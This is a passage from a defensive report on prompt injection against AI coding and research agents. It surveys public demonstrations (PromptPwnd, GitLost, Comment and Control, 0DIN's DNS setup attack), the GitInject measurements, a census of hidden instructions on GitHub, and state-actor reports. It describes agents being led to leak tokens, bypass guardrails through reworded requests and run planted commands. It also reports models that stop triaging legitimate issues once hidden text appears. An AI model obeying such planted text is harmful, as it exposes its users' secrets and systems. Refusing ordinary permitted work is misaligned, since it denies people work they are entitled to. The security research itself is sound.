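Many projects now run agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs, called workflows, in response to events in a repository. For example, when a stranger opens an issue, GitHub can start a job that gives the agent the issue's text and the credentials it needs to respond, with no user present to confirm its actions.

Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 post for the security company Aikido, described such a workflow in Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. A triage agent there held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. Although its tools could do little more than print text and view, edit or comment on issues, Daelman got it to leak credentials. His payload was written to look like an extra part of the project's own instructions, and the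 agent replaced the text of the issue with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. He tested this on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. Google fixed its workflow within four days of Aikido's report.

The workflow already guarded against an older kind of attack by passing the issue's text through environment variables, which stop a shell from running the text as a command. The model still read the text and followed it, much as one would expect from the comparison with SQL injection in section 1.

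Daelman found that the equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI had safer defaults, because they run only when the person who triggers them already has write access to the repository. He reports that if a project switches this check off in Anthropic's tool, an attacker can almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. With OpenAI's tool, the project must also weaken a second setting. Aikido says that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the vulnerable pattern, but it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found.

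On 15 April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he calls Comment and Control. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he confirmed it against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. The payloads were in pull request titles, issue text and comments. According to VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the stolen secrets came back as comments or commits, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

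A copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster gives more detail on Gemini CLI and Copilot Agent. Gemini CLI posted its own key publicly on the issue, and Google paid a $1,337 bounty. Copilot Agent was better protected. Outside the model, GitHub filtered the agent's environment, scanned for secrets and put the agent behind a firewall, but Guan got past all three defences. A firewall around such an agent has to let it reach GitHub to do its work, so stolen secrets can leave through GitHub.

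All three vendors paid bounties, but VibecodedThis reports in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* that none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. A laboratory that relies on advisories to learn which of its tools need attention would have missed the flaws in all three tools.

### GitLost, step by step

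GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows in February 2026, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. A team describes a job in ordinary language, and an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot carries it out. Levi's *GitLost*, published on 6 July, describes how the security company Noma got such an agent to publish the contents of a private repository.

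1. An organisation had a workflow in a public repository. It started whenever an issue was assigned to someone, read the issue's title and text, and replied in a comment. Its configuration also let the agent read the organisation's other repositories, including the private ones.
2. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer.
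3. An automated process assigned the issue, which started the agent.
4. The agent followed the request and fetched the README files of the public repository and a private one.
5. It posted both in a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read them.

GitHub had guardrails against this. Levi varied the request until adding one ordinary connective word led the model to reframe its answer instead of refusing.

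The agent could read the private repository, which the attacker could not, and it took requests from strangers and answered them in public. The issue would have leaked nothing secret if the workflow had been able to read only its own public repository, and the attacker could not have started the workflow if only employees had been allowed to. Levi's agent leaked only a README, but the permission that let it read that file would generally let it read source code too. Section 2 argued that a triage agent has little to offer an attacker if the laboratory keeps its public and private systems separate, and GitLost is an example of what can happen when they are connected.

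The steps of placement, retrieval and conversion make an attack through a preprint uncertain, but they took almost no effort here. The attacker mainly had to find wording that the model would obey, and could keep opening issues until one worked. However, each failed attempt stays publicly visible until somebody deletes it.

The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that, according to Noma, the flaw had no code fix, and that GitHub had not yet documented it. An organisation can withdraw the agent's access to other repositories without waiting for GitHub. The demonstration doesn't show how many organisations had granted that access.

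### A repository that looks clean

The attacks described so far used text posted to the victim's own project. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) instead put everything in a repository that the attacker owns. They work for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, which published the attack on 25 June.

The repository's notes describe an ordinary first-time setup. When the developer asks Claude Code to get the project running, the agent installs the package and tries to use it, but the package stops with an error message containing the command to initialise it. The agent runs that command, as a developer would. The command starts a script that looks up a value in DNS, the internet's address directory, which can also hold short pieces of text. The script then runs whatever comes back. In the demonstration, this gave the attacker remote control of the machine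 with all the developer's access, including any cloud keys and GitHub tokens stored in the environment. The developer saw only two status lines, one for the start of setup and one for the environment being ready.

A person who followed the same notes would have fallen for the attack too. The attack is still prompt injection, because the agent obeyed an outsider's instructions, which its user had never seen. As in the README experiments in section 4, the payload was part of the job the user had asked for, so there was little to make the model refuse.

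Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack. The harmful command is not in the repository, and the attacker can change it at any time by editing one DNS record. But the script that runs an unknown command from the internet is in the repository, and a careful reviewer would stop at it. Hall and Engelbrecht give no success rate and no response from Anthropic.

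### Eleven attacks on live workflows

These demonstrations don't show how often such attacks fail. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of automation more systematically in *GitInject*. Their tool creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a workflow, delivers the payload as an outside contributor would, and then checks what the agent did. They ran eleven attacks against five workflows that use Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Gemini and the coding agent Cline. Of the 23 pairings where the attack suited the workflow, 15 had an attack that worked on at least one model.

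The payload's location mattered a great deal. Some payloads were in the text of a pull request or issue, and others were in the project's instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. When an agent reviews an outsider's pull request, the workflow first copies the proposed version of the project, including any instruction file the outsider has added. Before the review begins, the program around the model loads that file as though the project's owner had written it.

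| Model | Attacks that worked through pull request or issue text | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
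| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every payload in pull requests and issues, but only two refused those in the instruction files. The wording of the payload didn't explain the difference. A request for the Gemini key failed in all five runs on each Gemini model when it came in a pull request's description, and worked in all five when it came in the instruction file. Ten rewordings of each of two payloads gave the same split on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table leaves out an attack that only runs up the project's bill by making the agent write at length. That attack worked on every provider's workflow, including one running Opus 4.7.

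One attack through instruction files targeted the agent's judgement. The pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, plus an instruction file saying that a separate team reviews such code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not report the flaw. In a comparison run without the file, Claude reported it. This attack is closer to the corruption example in section 2 than most of the benchmark attacks in section 3 are, since the agent steals nothing and its review looks normal.

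Isbarov and colleagues also repeated two Claude Code attacks on GitLab and Hugging Face, using workflows they wrote themselves. The instruction file attack worked in all five runs on each site. On Hugging Face, a request for the access token in an ordinary pull request description also worked every time, though the same request failed on the other two sites. They suggest that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the owner's instructions from a visitor's text, but didn't test this.

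The results have several limitations. Google's published Gemini workflow doesn't give the project's secrets to jobs started by an outsider's pull request. The researchers switched to an option that does, which Google documents with a security warning. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still work up to 43.4% of the time, by the researchers' own calculation. They reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the payloads, so some of the attacks may no longer work. Newer models have also replaced the best ones in the table.

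The study also tested the simulated benchmarks behind many published success rates. It ran the same injection tasks in three simulators (AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu) and on live workflows, comparing 69 combinations of task and model. Fourteen attacks worked live. AgentDojo missed ten of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all fourteen. Another eight attacks succeeded in AgentDojo but were blocked live by GitHub's own restrictions. The attacks that worked live often depended on things that a real workflow leaves on the machine and a simulated one lacks, such as a stored login. A low attack success rate in a simulator is therefore weak evidence about agents that run on real machines, as research agents do.

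### Where the 84% comes from

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report success rates of up to 84% against AI code editors in *Your AI, My Shell*, higher than most rates in section 3. They tested two popular editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, with models from mid-2025. They put the payloads in rules files, which tell an editor's agent how to write code for a project. Many developers download these files from public collections. Each of the 314 payloads was an instruction to carry out an action from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, such as listing the machine's settings, searching for passwords or creating a user account. The researchers then asked the agent to tidy up a project according to the rules.

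With Cursor choosing the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the payloads worked, depending on the project. The researchers also tested specific models on one project. Claude 4 Sonnet followed 69.1% of the payloads in Cursor but only 52.2% in Copilot, so the choice of editor can evidently matter a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro in Copilot had the lowest rate, 41.1%.

Several choices pushed these rates up. The researchers set both editors to run commands without asking. Agents are meant to obey the rules file, like the instruction files in GitInject, so these rates don't apply to text in a paper or an issue. A payload also counted as successful if the agent ran only part of the command. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6% of the successes, which would put the top rate nearer 75%. Many payloads only required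 the agent to inspect the machine, and those worked 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for the few that sent data out.

The payload's framing also mattered. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, 15 worked with the original framing, which presented the command as a mandatory first step, and at most one worked without that label. The researchers ran each payload only once and did not try to disguise the requests, so a determined attacker might have done better.

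In one variation, the payload contained an instruction to write a command into the project's main program instead of running it. In 88.2% of 314 tests, the resulting code contained what the attacker wanted. The command then runs whenever somebody runs the program, so requiring a person to approve the commands the agent runs wouldn't stop it. This variation applies directly to machine-learning research agents, which routinely write code that other people and jobs will run.

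### What a working attack proves

A demonstration on a real product proves that, under at least one configuration, an outsider's text reached the agent, the model obeyed it, and the agent's tools and network let the result out. Most benchmarks show less than this. A demonstration also refutes any general claim that the product's safeguards prevent such attacks. For example, Guan needed to get past GitHub's three defences only once to show that they could fail.

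Testing an attack only from the repository owner's account can suggest a serious vulnerability that outsiders cannot exploit. Isbarov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest attacks, and one of its ideas was to plant instructions in the error logs of a failing test. The attack worked in all five runs from the owner's account, and the agent moved a release label onto unreviewed code. When the researchers tried it from an outsider's account, GitHub never started the job.

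One successful attack is weak evidence of how often that attack would work. Researchers usually publish the attempt that succeeded, and Levi's post mentions repeated variations but doesn't say how many. Daelman reported that an attacker could almost always get a token out of Anthropic's workflow once a project let anybody trigger it. Isbarov and colleagues tested a Claude triage workflow with that setting, and their request for the token failed in every run on all three Claude models. The payloads differed, and the models and the workflow may have changed between the two tests, so both results can be right, but a laboratory can't estimate its own risk from either.

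A demonstration does not show whether an attack will survive a fix, or whether a fix will stop the next attack. Vendors often block the route by which data leaked without changing the model. VPN Central's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories* describes CamoLeak, which a researcher disclosed in October 2025 and GitHub addressed by turning off images in Copilot Chat. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw, fixed by Anthropic in June 2025, that let a hijacked agent leak secrets through DNS requests. A year later, Hall and Engelbrecht used DNS to bring a command in. Nothing suggests that the earlier fix should have stopped this, and a laboratory that had installed it would still have been exposed.

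Invariant Labs, Aikido, Noma and 0DIN all sell security products or services, and some of their posts recommend those products as the remedy, so they have a reason to choose dramatic examples and describe the danger as widespread. That incentive affects their claims about prevalence, such as Aikido's Fortune 500 count, more than their accounts of the attacks, which others can check. Noma, for example, linked to its test issue and the record of the agent's run. Google's fix and the bounties for Comment and Control suggest that the vendors took the reports seriously. GitInject came mostly from university researchers, who declared no competing interests, though one of them works for an AI security company.

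### What a laboratory's research agents share with these products

A laboratory's researchers may use the same coding agents, and the 0DIN attack would then need no changes, because research agents routinely set up strangers' code. Researchers are also tempted to approve commands in advance for long runs, and Liu and colleagues measured their rates with commands approved this way.

Instruction files might also be used to attack a laboratory. An agent that downloads a new paper's code and starts work inside its folder may load an instruction file that the paper's authors put there. GitInject tested only reviews of pull requests, so it is unclear whether this attack would work as reliably. That depends partly on how the agent's program decides which folders to trust.

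Other conditions for these attacks are easier to avoid. Strangers could start the agents in PromptPwnd and GitLost, but an internal research agent starts when an employee asks it to, so an attacker can't keep opening issues until a wording works. In the GitHub MCP case, Comment and Control and GitLost, the agent also published the stolen data on a GitHub page. A research agent seldom needs to post in public, and if it can't, the attacker needs another way to get the data out. The remote control in 0DIN's attack, for instance, needed a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's server.

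A laboratory can recreate these conditions by accident. If it publishes open-source code, its researchers' accounts can probably both read private repositories and write to public ones. An agent connected to such an account is in the same position as the one Invariant Labs attacked, and a researcher can expose it to the attack just by asking it to look through the public project's issues. Separating the two kinds of access takes some work, but the agent can still do most of its research.

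Attacks that corrupt research, like the example in section 2, require only an agent that reads outside code and changes the laboratory's own code. They work without a token, public page or outside connection.

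## What has been found planted in the wild, and what is known of states

The attacks in section 5 were demonstrations by security researchers. To learn what other people plant, researchers have searched large collections of public text for instructions aimed at AI systems. Companies that track state hackers also report on how those groups use AI. The two kinds of evidence barely overlap, because researchers can rarely identify who planted the instructions they find, and the companies rarely mention planted text in their reports on states.

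### Counting hidden text on GitHub

The count most relevant to a research laboratory is the GitHub census that Nakibly and Babo published in November 2026. They looked for text that GitHub doesn't display on the page but that an agent receives in the raw file. They collected every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026, about 95.1 million. To reach back to August 2025 and include comments, they added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, for a total of 142.7 million. They also scanned the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories.

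The researchers first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. In one month of GitHub text, this left 123 matches, of which 116 were false. People had used the words by coincidence, quoted a payload in a vulnerability report, or written tests for injection detectors. Searching for hidden text avoids this problem and works in any language. They then searched issues, pull requests and comments for HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't show.

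About 4.9 million items (3.4%) contained hidden text, even after a filter had removed the routine markers that bots leave. Nearly all of it was harmless, so the researchers narrowed it down in four steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, flagged 34,448 items as possibly aimed at an AI.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model with more context about each item, kept 13,141 of them.
3. A comparison with each project's templates removed 7,890 more. GitHub copies a template into every new issue or pull request, so a hidden line in it looks as though the person filing the issue wrote it.
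4. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 items individually and kept 2,281, in 435 repositories.

Human review mattered most for attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but only 32 were. Reviewers found another 11 attacks among items the models had put in a milder category. A laboratory that relied on a model alone to search for payloads would therefore get about 30 false alarms for each real attack. Nobody knows how many attacks the first model missed, because no one read the items it rejected.

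Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make somebody else's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. They exclude owners testing their own agents and harmless probes that are plainly tests. They do count payloads that send data to request-capture services, which are websites that record whatever is sent to them. Security researchers like these services, but thieves can use them just as easily. Six of the attacks they found used one, so some of the attackers were probably researchers or people hoping for a bug bounty.

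### The 43 attacks

The census found 43 attacks in issues and pull requests, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal the agent's secrets, such as access tokens, sixteen to use the agent for a side job, and eight to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request.

The attackers chose their targets with some care. Twenty-four attacks addressed a particular agent that the targeted project runs: 17 addressed a triage agent, five an agent that runs automated tests and builds, and two a code reviewer. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields (see section 2). Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, a search-software company. Eight of those 19 were in projects run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models. So strangers are already planting instructions for AI laboratories' agents, though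 only for the public-facing ones.

One of the eight appeared in July 2026 in the repository of Gemini CLI. Maintainers saw an ordinary bug report about API keys. In the hidden part, the writer claimed that the project's duplicate-finding agent was in a special maintenance mode and asked it to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it. In another hidden note, in Microsoft's agent-framework project, the writer claimed that somebody had already reviewed the issue and told the triage agent to let it through.

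Other injections were cruder or odder. One account filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories, telling any agent that tried to fix it to star all the account's projects first. A user of a small Discord game asked for a new command and hid in the request an instruction for the coding agent to give him a million points and keep this secret during review. This is a small version of section 2's corruption example, since the attacker wanted a lasting change to the code and relied on the agent treating a user's request as a specification.

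The census also found attacks in four of the two million READMEs, two originals and a renamed copy of each. In one original, the project's lead developer told AI visitors to buy a cryptocurrency token. The other, from the machine-learning project LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, instructed any coding agent to download everything, launch a container and run the whole training sequence without asking the user. The maintainers may only have wanted to save their users some clicks, but this finding is the closest to a research agent's work, because an agent reading the README could start an expensive job that nobody had approved.

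Of the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and only two were less than a month old. These ages suggest the accounts weren't throwaways, which fits researchers and bounty hunters but would also fit an attacker who had prepared accounts in advance.

Nakibly and Babo checked the attacks again on 10 November. Thirty-four were still online with the hidden text intact, one had changed and eight were gone. The account that filed the eleven identical issues had removed seven of those eight, so only one attacked project, run by Microsoft, had deleted a payload. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue. Section 2 assumed that discovery ends an attacker's campaign, but on GitHub a payload may stay readable for months even after a maintainer has seen it.

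### Notes that projects leave for their own agents

Attacks made up only 2% of the 2,281 findings. Another 345 were defensive, such as a line telling contributors' agents not to fill in the section that a person must write. A further 374 steered what an AI writes, often by asking a review tool to answer in Japanese. One pull request to a widely used Python project began with a plan for AI agents, labeled as invisible to human reviewers. The author seems to have meant no harm, but the practice gets maintainers used to their agents reading different text than they do.

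The remaining 1,519 findings, two thirds of the total, were notes that 178 projects left for their own agents or for the scripts that direct them. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a hidden note in the thread, then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the task goes to the agent with the earliest claim. Such notes rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests between June and September 2026. Five projects account for 56% of the notes, but the number of projects leaving them also grew, from 11 in June to 69 in September.

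Anyone who can comment can forge such a note (section 2). In ten projects, 47 notes record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and an attacker would have most reason to copy these. Whether a copy would work depends on whether the agent or script checks who posted it. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine that code, and they found no attack that copied a note a project uses. In the message-board test in section 3, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 52% of the instructions that seemed to come from other agents, which is a reason to expect that some models would believe a forged note.

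A laboratory's risk depends on where its research agents keep such notes. An outsider can join in if the agents coordinate in the threads of a public project, but not if they use a private repository.

### Replaying the attacks

The census covers what people planted, but not what happened when an agent read it. To estimate that, Nakibly and Babo gave each of the 43 attacks to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models had mock tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools each model tried to use, without running any of the commands.

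They gave each model every item twice, once as the raw text and once with the HTML comments removed. They counted an action as obeying the hidden text only if the model took it when the text was present and not when it was removed. This control matters because an agent may list a directory or add a label as part of its normal work.

| Model | Carried out the attack (of 43) | Named the injection | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
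|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Four models never carried out an attack. Luna carried out seven in full and one in part. It called an attacker's server and printed environment variables in one case, sent details of the machine to a collector in another, and applied the attacker's labels in four. It followed four of the eight injections meant to forge a verdict but only four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. The difference fits the pattern in sections 4 and 5, because a wrong label, unlike a request for a token, looks like part of a triage agent's job.

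Luna's result also shows how poorly a general score predicts performance on a particular job. OpenAI's automated attacker had succeeded slightly less often against Luna than against Terra (section 3), but Luna was the only one of the five models that failed in the replay. Projects are likely to pick a small, fast model such as Luna for an agent that runs on every new issue, so it is also likely to encounter such payloads.

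Each model gave only one response per item, which probably makes the results look better than they would be in use. A real agent works in many steps, so the replay would have missed a model that read some files first and ran the attacker's command later. The researchers also ran each combination only once, so they could have missed a payload that works some of the time. With 43 attempts and no successes, the rule of thumb from section 3 still allows a success rate of up to about 7% on similar attacks. These attackers hadn't tuned their wording to these models, as a patient attacker would.

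The refusals also blocked legitimate work. Opus 5.5 returned nothing for 22 of the 43 items and for six of the cleaned ones, so the hidden text stopped it from doing the triage in roughly 16 cases. Sonnet 5.5 failed to triage about 12 for the same reason, though it also finished many tasks while warning about the injection. Anyone can therefore stop such an agent from handling an issue by hiding a crude attack in it, even if the model doesn't obey the attack. If a research agent behaved the same way, a suspicious sentence in a paper's source could keep it from reading the paper. Nobody has tested this, but an attacker who only wanted to slow a laboratory down would find it much easier than getting an agent to obey an instruction.

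### The open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) analysed about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, reviewed the matches, and confirmed about 15,400 injections. About 3,300 of these came from Censys and Shodan, search engines for internet-connected servers, and can't be used to measure how common injections are because the researchers found them by querying for the phrases directly. The other 12,075 came from the Common Crawl data, a rate of about ten per million addresses.

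The most common wording in these injections is an instruction to return random numbers. More than half of all the injections are meant to spoil an AI's output in this or a similar way, about 4,100 to restrict the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 to catch bots. Only 13 were meant to extract data. (One injection can have several aims.) Site operators wrote four fifths of the injections in the archive, and 54 templates account for 95% of all the injections the researchers found. The main conflict on the web is between site owners and the companies that scrape their pages, and it affects research agents even though they are not the targets.

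To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page given in four forms, for 5,200 runs in total. When the page was plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs, and small models did so in 8.0%. With HTML, the rate was 1.1%, apparently because the markup shows a model that a passage is hidden. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, when models received the server's full response, but about a quarter of those runs failed, mostly because the input was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

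The plain-text result matters for research agents because the conversion to plain text described in section 1 removes signs that an author meant to hide a passage. Otherwise, the test is weak evidence of how research agents behave, since the models had no tools and only one task.

In April 2026, Google described a sweep of Common Crawl. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each passage, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, instructions to promote a business, requests that AI systems stay away, and one page that sent AI visitors to a text that never finishes loading. Some injections were malicious. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* mentions instructions to collect credentials and send them to an email address. Others were instructions for an AI assistant to delete all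 the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion instructions were unlikely to work, and it found few injections that used the better techniques researchers had already published.

Google reported that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the underlying counts, and it describes the attempts to steal data as few, so the increase may amount to a modest number of pages. Because Google repeated the same search on several snapshots, the direction of the trend is more believable than its size.

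Later reports suggest that criminals have become more interested in indirect injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text that tries to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. By August, according to Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents this way. A thief seeking payments benefits from reaching as many agents as possible, so these payloads should show up in searches of the public web. A state targeting one laboratory has no reason to spread its payload so widely.

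### What investigators report about states

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) investigates intrusions, tracks state hackers and can see how they misuse Gemini, Google's model. Its February 2026 report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, said the group had seen no direct attacks by state-backed groups on frontier models or generative AI products in 2025. It had seen many attempts to copy Gemini by asking it large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. Google attributed these attempts to companies and researchers around the world, not to intelligence services.

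State groups mostly used Gemini as an assistant. An Iranian group used it to look up email addresses and write convincing approaches to its targets, a North Korean group to study job roles at defence and security companies, and Chinese groups to fix their code and plan tests of American networks. One group, probably the Chinese group APT41, repeatedly gave Gemini the README pages of open-source tools and asked for explanations, so state hackers' assistants also read documentation written by strangers.

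A payload in a preprint might not count as a direct attack on a frontier model, since its target is the laboratory that runs the agent. If that agent ran on another company's model, Google would probably never see the attempt. The February statement is good evidence that state groups weren't openly attacking Gemini, but weaker evidence about whether they were planting documents.

The group's May report describes AI as both a tool for attackers and a high-value target, and its September report gives details. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that compromised open-source packages and put malicious files in the hidden folders where AI coding assistants keep their settings. UNC6780 sold the AI credentials it stole to other criminals. SecurityBrief Asia adds that the techniques Google saw in such supply-chain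 attacks included prompt injection meant to influence how AI systems analyse malicious code. So criminals have already combined poisoned packages with planted text, but they used the text to protect their malware from inspection.

The state group that matters most to a laboratory is UNC6508, the Chinese espionage group from section 2, which Google says seeks proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions. AI is one of its many interests. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* lists others between September 2023 and November 2025, including military strategy, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* reports that Google noticed the group in early 2025, while CyberScoop reports late 2025. By either date, the group had been inside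 some networks for well over a year.

UNC6508 got its information by breaking into networks and staying there, and none of these accounts mentions planted instructions. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group of running AI models inside clouds it had already breached, which gave it free computing power and less outside monitoring. An intelligence service could use the same arrangement to test planted instructions on an open-weight model without any AI company seeing them.

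Reports from the autumn describe state groups using AI agents to break into organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a campaign by a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. Starting on 17 October, the group used a system of AI agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into nine of them and continued working there. A person chose the targets and stepped in at decision points, and the agents picked the commands. Microsoft reported that another group, Storm-0940, used the same system separately.

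In November Google reported what it called probably the first fully automated cyberattack. According to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the hackers' AI agents compared software before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, and attacked French websites. The hackers wrote their technical notes in Russian, but that doesn't show they worked for the Russian state.

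LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* summarises a report by the security company TrendAI on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. In one case, Russian-linked hackers, whose campaign Anthropic first reported, had AI agents rewrite their malware until security software no longer detected it. The same method would work for rewriting planted instructions until a scanner no longer detected them. In another, North Korean operatives used AI-generated CVs and live help in interviews to get hired by the companies they wanted access to. A state with an employee inside a laboratory has little need to plant instructions for the laboratory's agents to read.

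### An injection by a Russia-aligned group

One public report does attribute planted instructions to a state-aligned group. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) said in September that the hacking group UAC-0099 had put a prompt about nuclear weapons in a malicious script to interfere with AI tools that defenders use to analyse code. The prompt presumably works by making the model refuse to continue, much as Opus 5.5 stopped answering in the replay.

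This fits section 1's definition of indirect prompt injection, since the instructions sit in a file that somebody else's model reads during its work. But the group's aim was to keep a malware-inspection tool from reporting what it found, not to steer a research agent or use an agent's access. The label "Russia-aligned" does not mean that the Russian government was found to have ordered the operation.

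As of mid-November 2026, no government, laboratory or security company appears to have publicly attributed an injection against a research agent to a state. At least one state-aligned group, UAC-0099, knows the technique and will use it when convenient. It had good reason to, because its script was going to reach defenders anyway and adding a few sentences took almost no effort. Planting instructions in a paper or a popular library takes far more work, and the instructions may never reach the right agent.

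### Do states not use it, or does nobody see it?

No state is known to have planted instructions for research agents. States may not be doing this, or they may be doing it in ways that the counts and investigations miss.

States may not be using hidden text widely, because they have other methods that give them more control than a payload that some agent may read later. UNC6508 stole research for more than a year by ordinary intrusion, and North Korea gets its people hired. The publicly known examples of planted text also look amateurish, with random numbers, pranks and crude requests for tokens. If a state were using hidden text widely, it would probably have left some sign in the GitHub census, which covers every public issue and pull request from four months of 2026.

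That last argument holds only for the channel the census covers well. The counts cover most of the other channels described in Section 2 badly or not at all.

| Where a state might plant the text | Would these counts find it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden in a new GitHub issue or pull request | Probably, for June to September 2026 |
| In a reply to somebody else's issue | Rarely. The comments came from GH Archive, which by August held only about 2% as many issues as the full crawl |
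| As a visible setup step in a README | No, because the census looks only for hidden text |
| In an instruction file or a code comment | No, because the census did not read these files |
| On a web page that shows the payload only to chosen agents | No, as Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge |
| In a preprint's source, or as a false result with no instruction | No. Neither search was designed for either |

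The channels not covered include the more promising ones for an attacker. In the README experiments of section 4, the payload looked like a normal installation step and human reviewers missed it. In GitInject (section 5), instruction files worked on models that refused the same request when it appeared in a pull request. A competent state would have read this research and have little reason to hide a crude command in an HTML comment.

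Even when a count finds a payload, it doesn't show who wrote it. A state could have written one of the 43 attacks on GitHub, perhaps one of the nine that used the target's real tool names, and nobody could tell from a few sentences and an old account. Nothing suggests that a state did, and the evidence fits bounty hunters at least as well.

The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against state use the more likely it is that such use would be publicly attributed. Let *q* be the chance of public attribution if states were doing this, and *p* the probability someone gave to state use before learning that no case is known. Ignoring false attributions, the updated probability is *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). Starting from 50%, it falls to 17% if *q* is 80%, but only to 47% if *q* is 10%.

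For targeted payloads, *q* is probably nearer the low end. Somebody has to notice the payload, connect it to a state and decide to publish. Each step is harder than in an ordinary intrusion, where investigators can compare malware, servers and stolen files. Even so, Google took more than a year to notice UNC6508. Laboratories also have commercial reasons not to disclose that an agent followed injected instructions. Research agents have been in wide use for only a short time, so a campaign that began this year might not become public until 2027 or 2028.

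For a large, careless campaign, *q* is much higher, so the lack of reports is real evidence that none has taken place. States have also probably found ordinary intrusion good enough so far. That could change if laboratories secure their networks better while their agents go on reading whatever strangers publish.

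## How exposure grows as agents work with less supervision

An agent that works with less supervision reads more outside documents per task, runs for longer, has wider access and asks a person for approval less often. It may also keep notes between sessions and read what other agents wrote. Each change gives planted text more chances to work or makes a successful attack more useful to the attacker. Researchers have measured some of these effects well but have hardly measured others.

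### Repeated exposure

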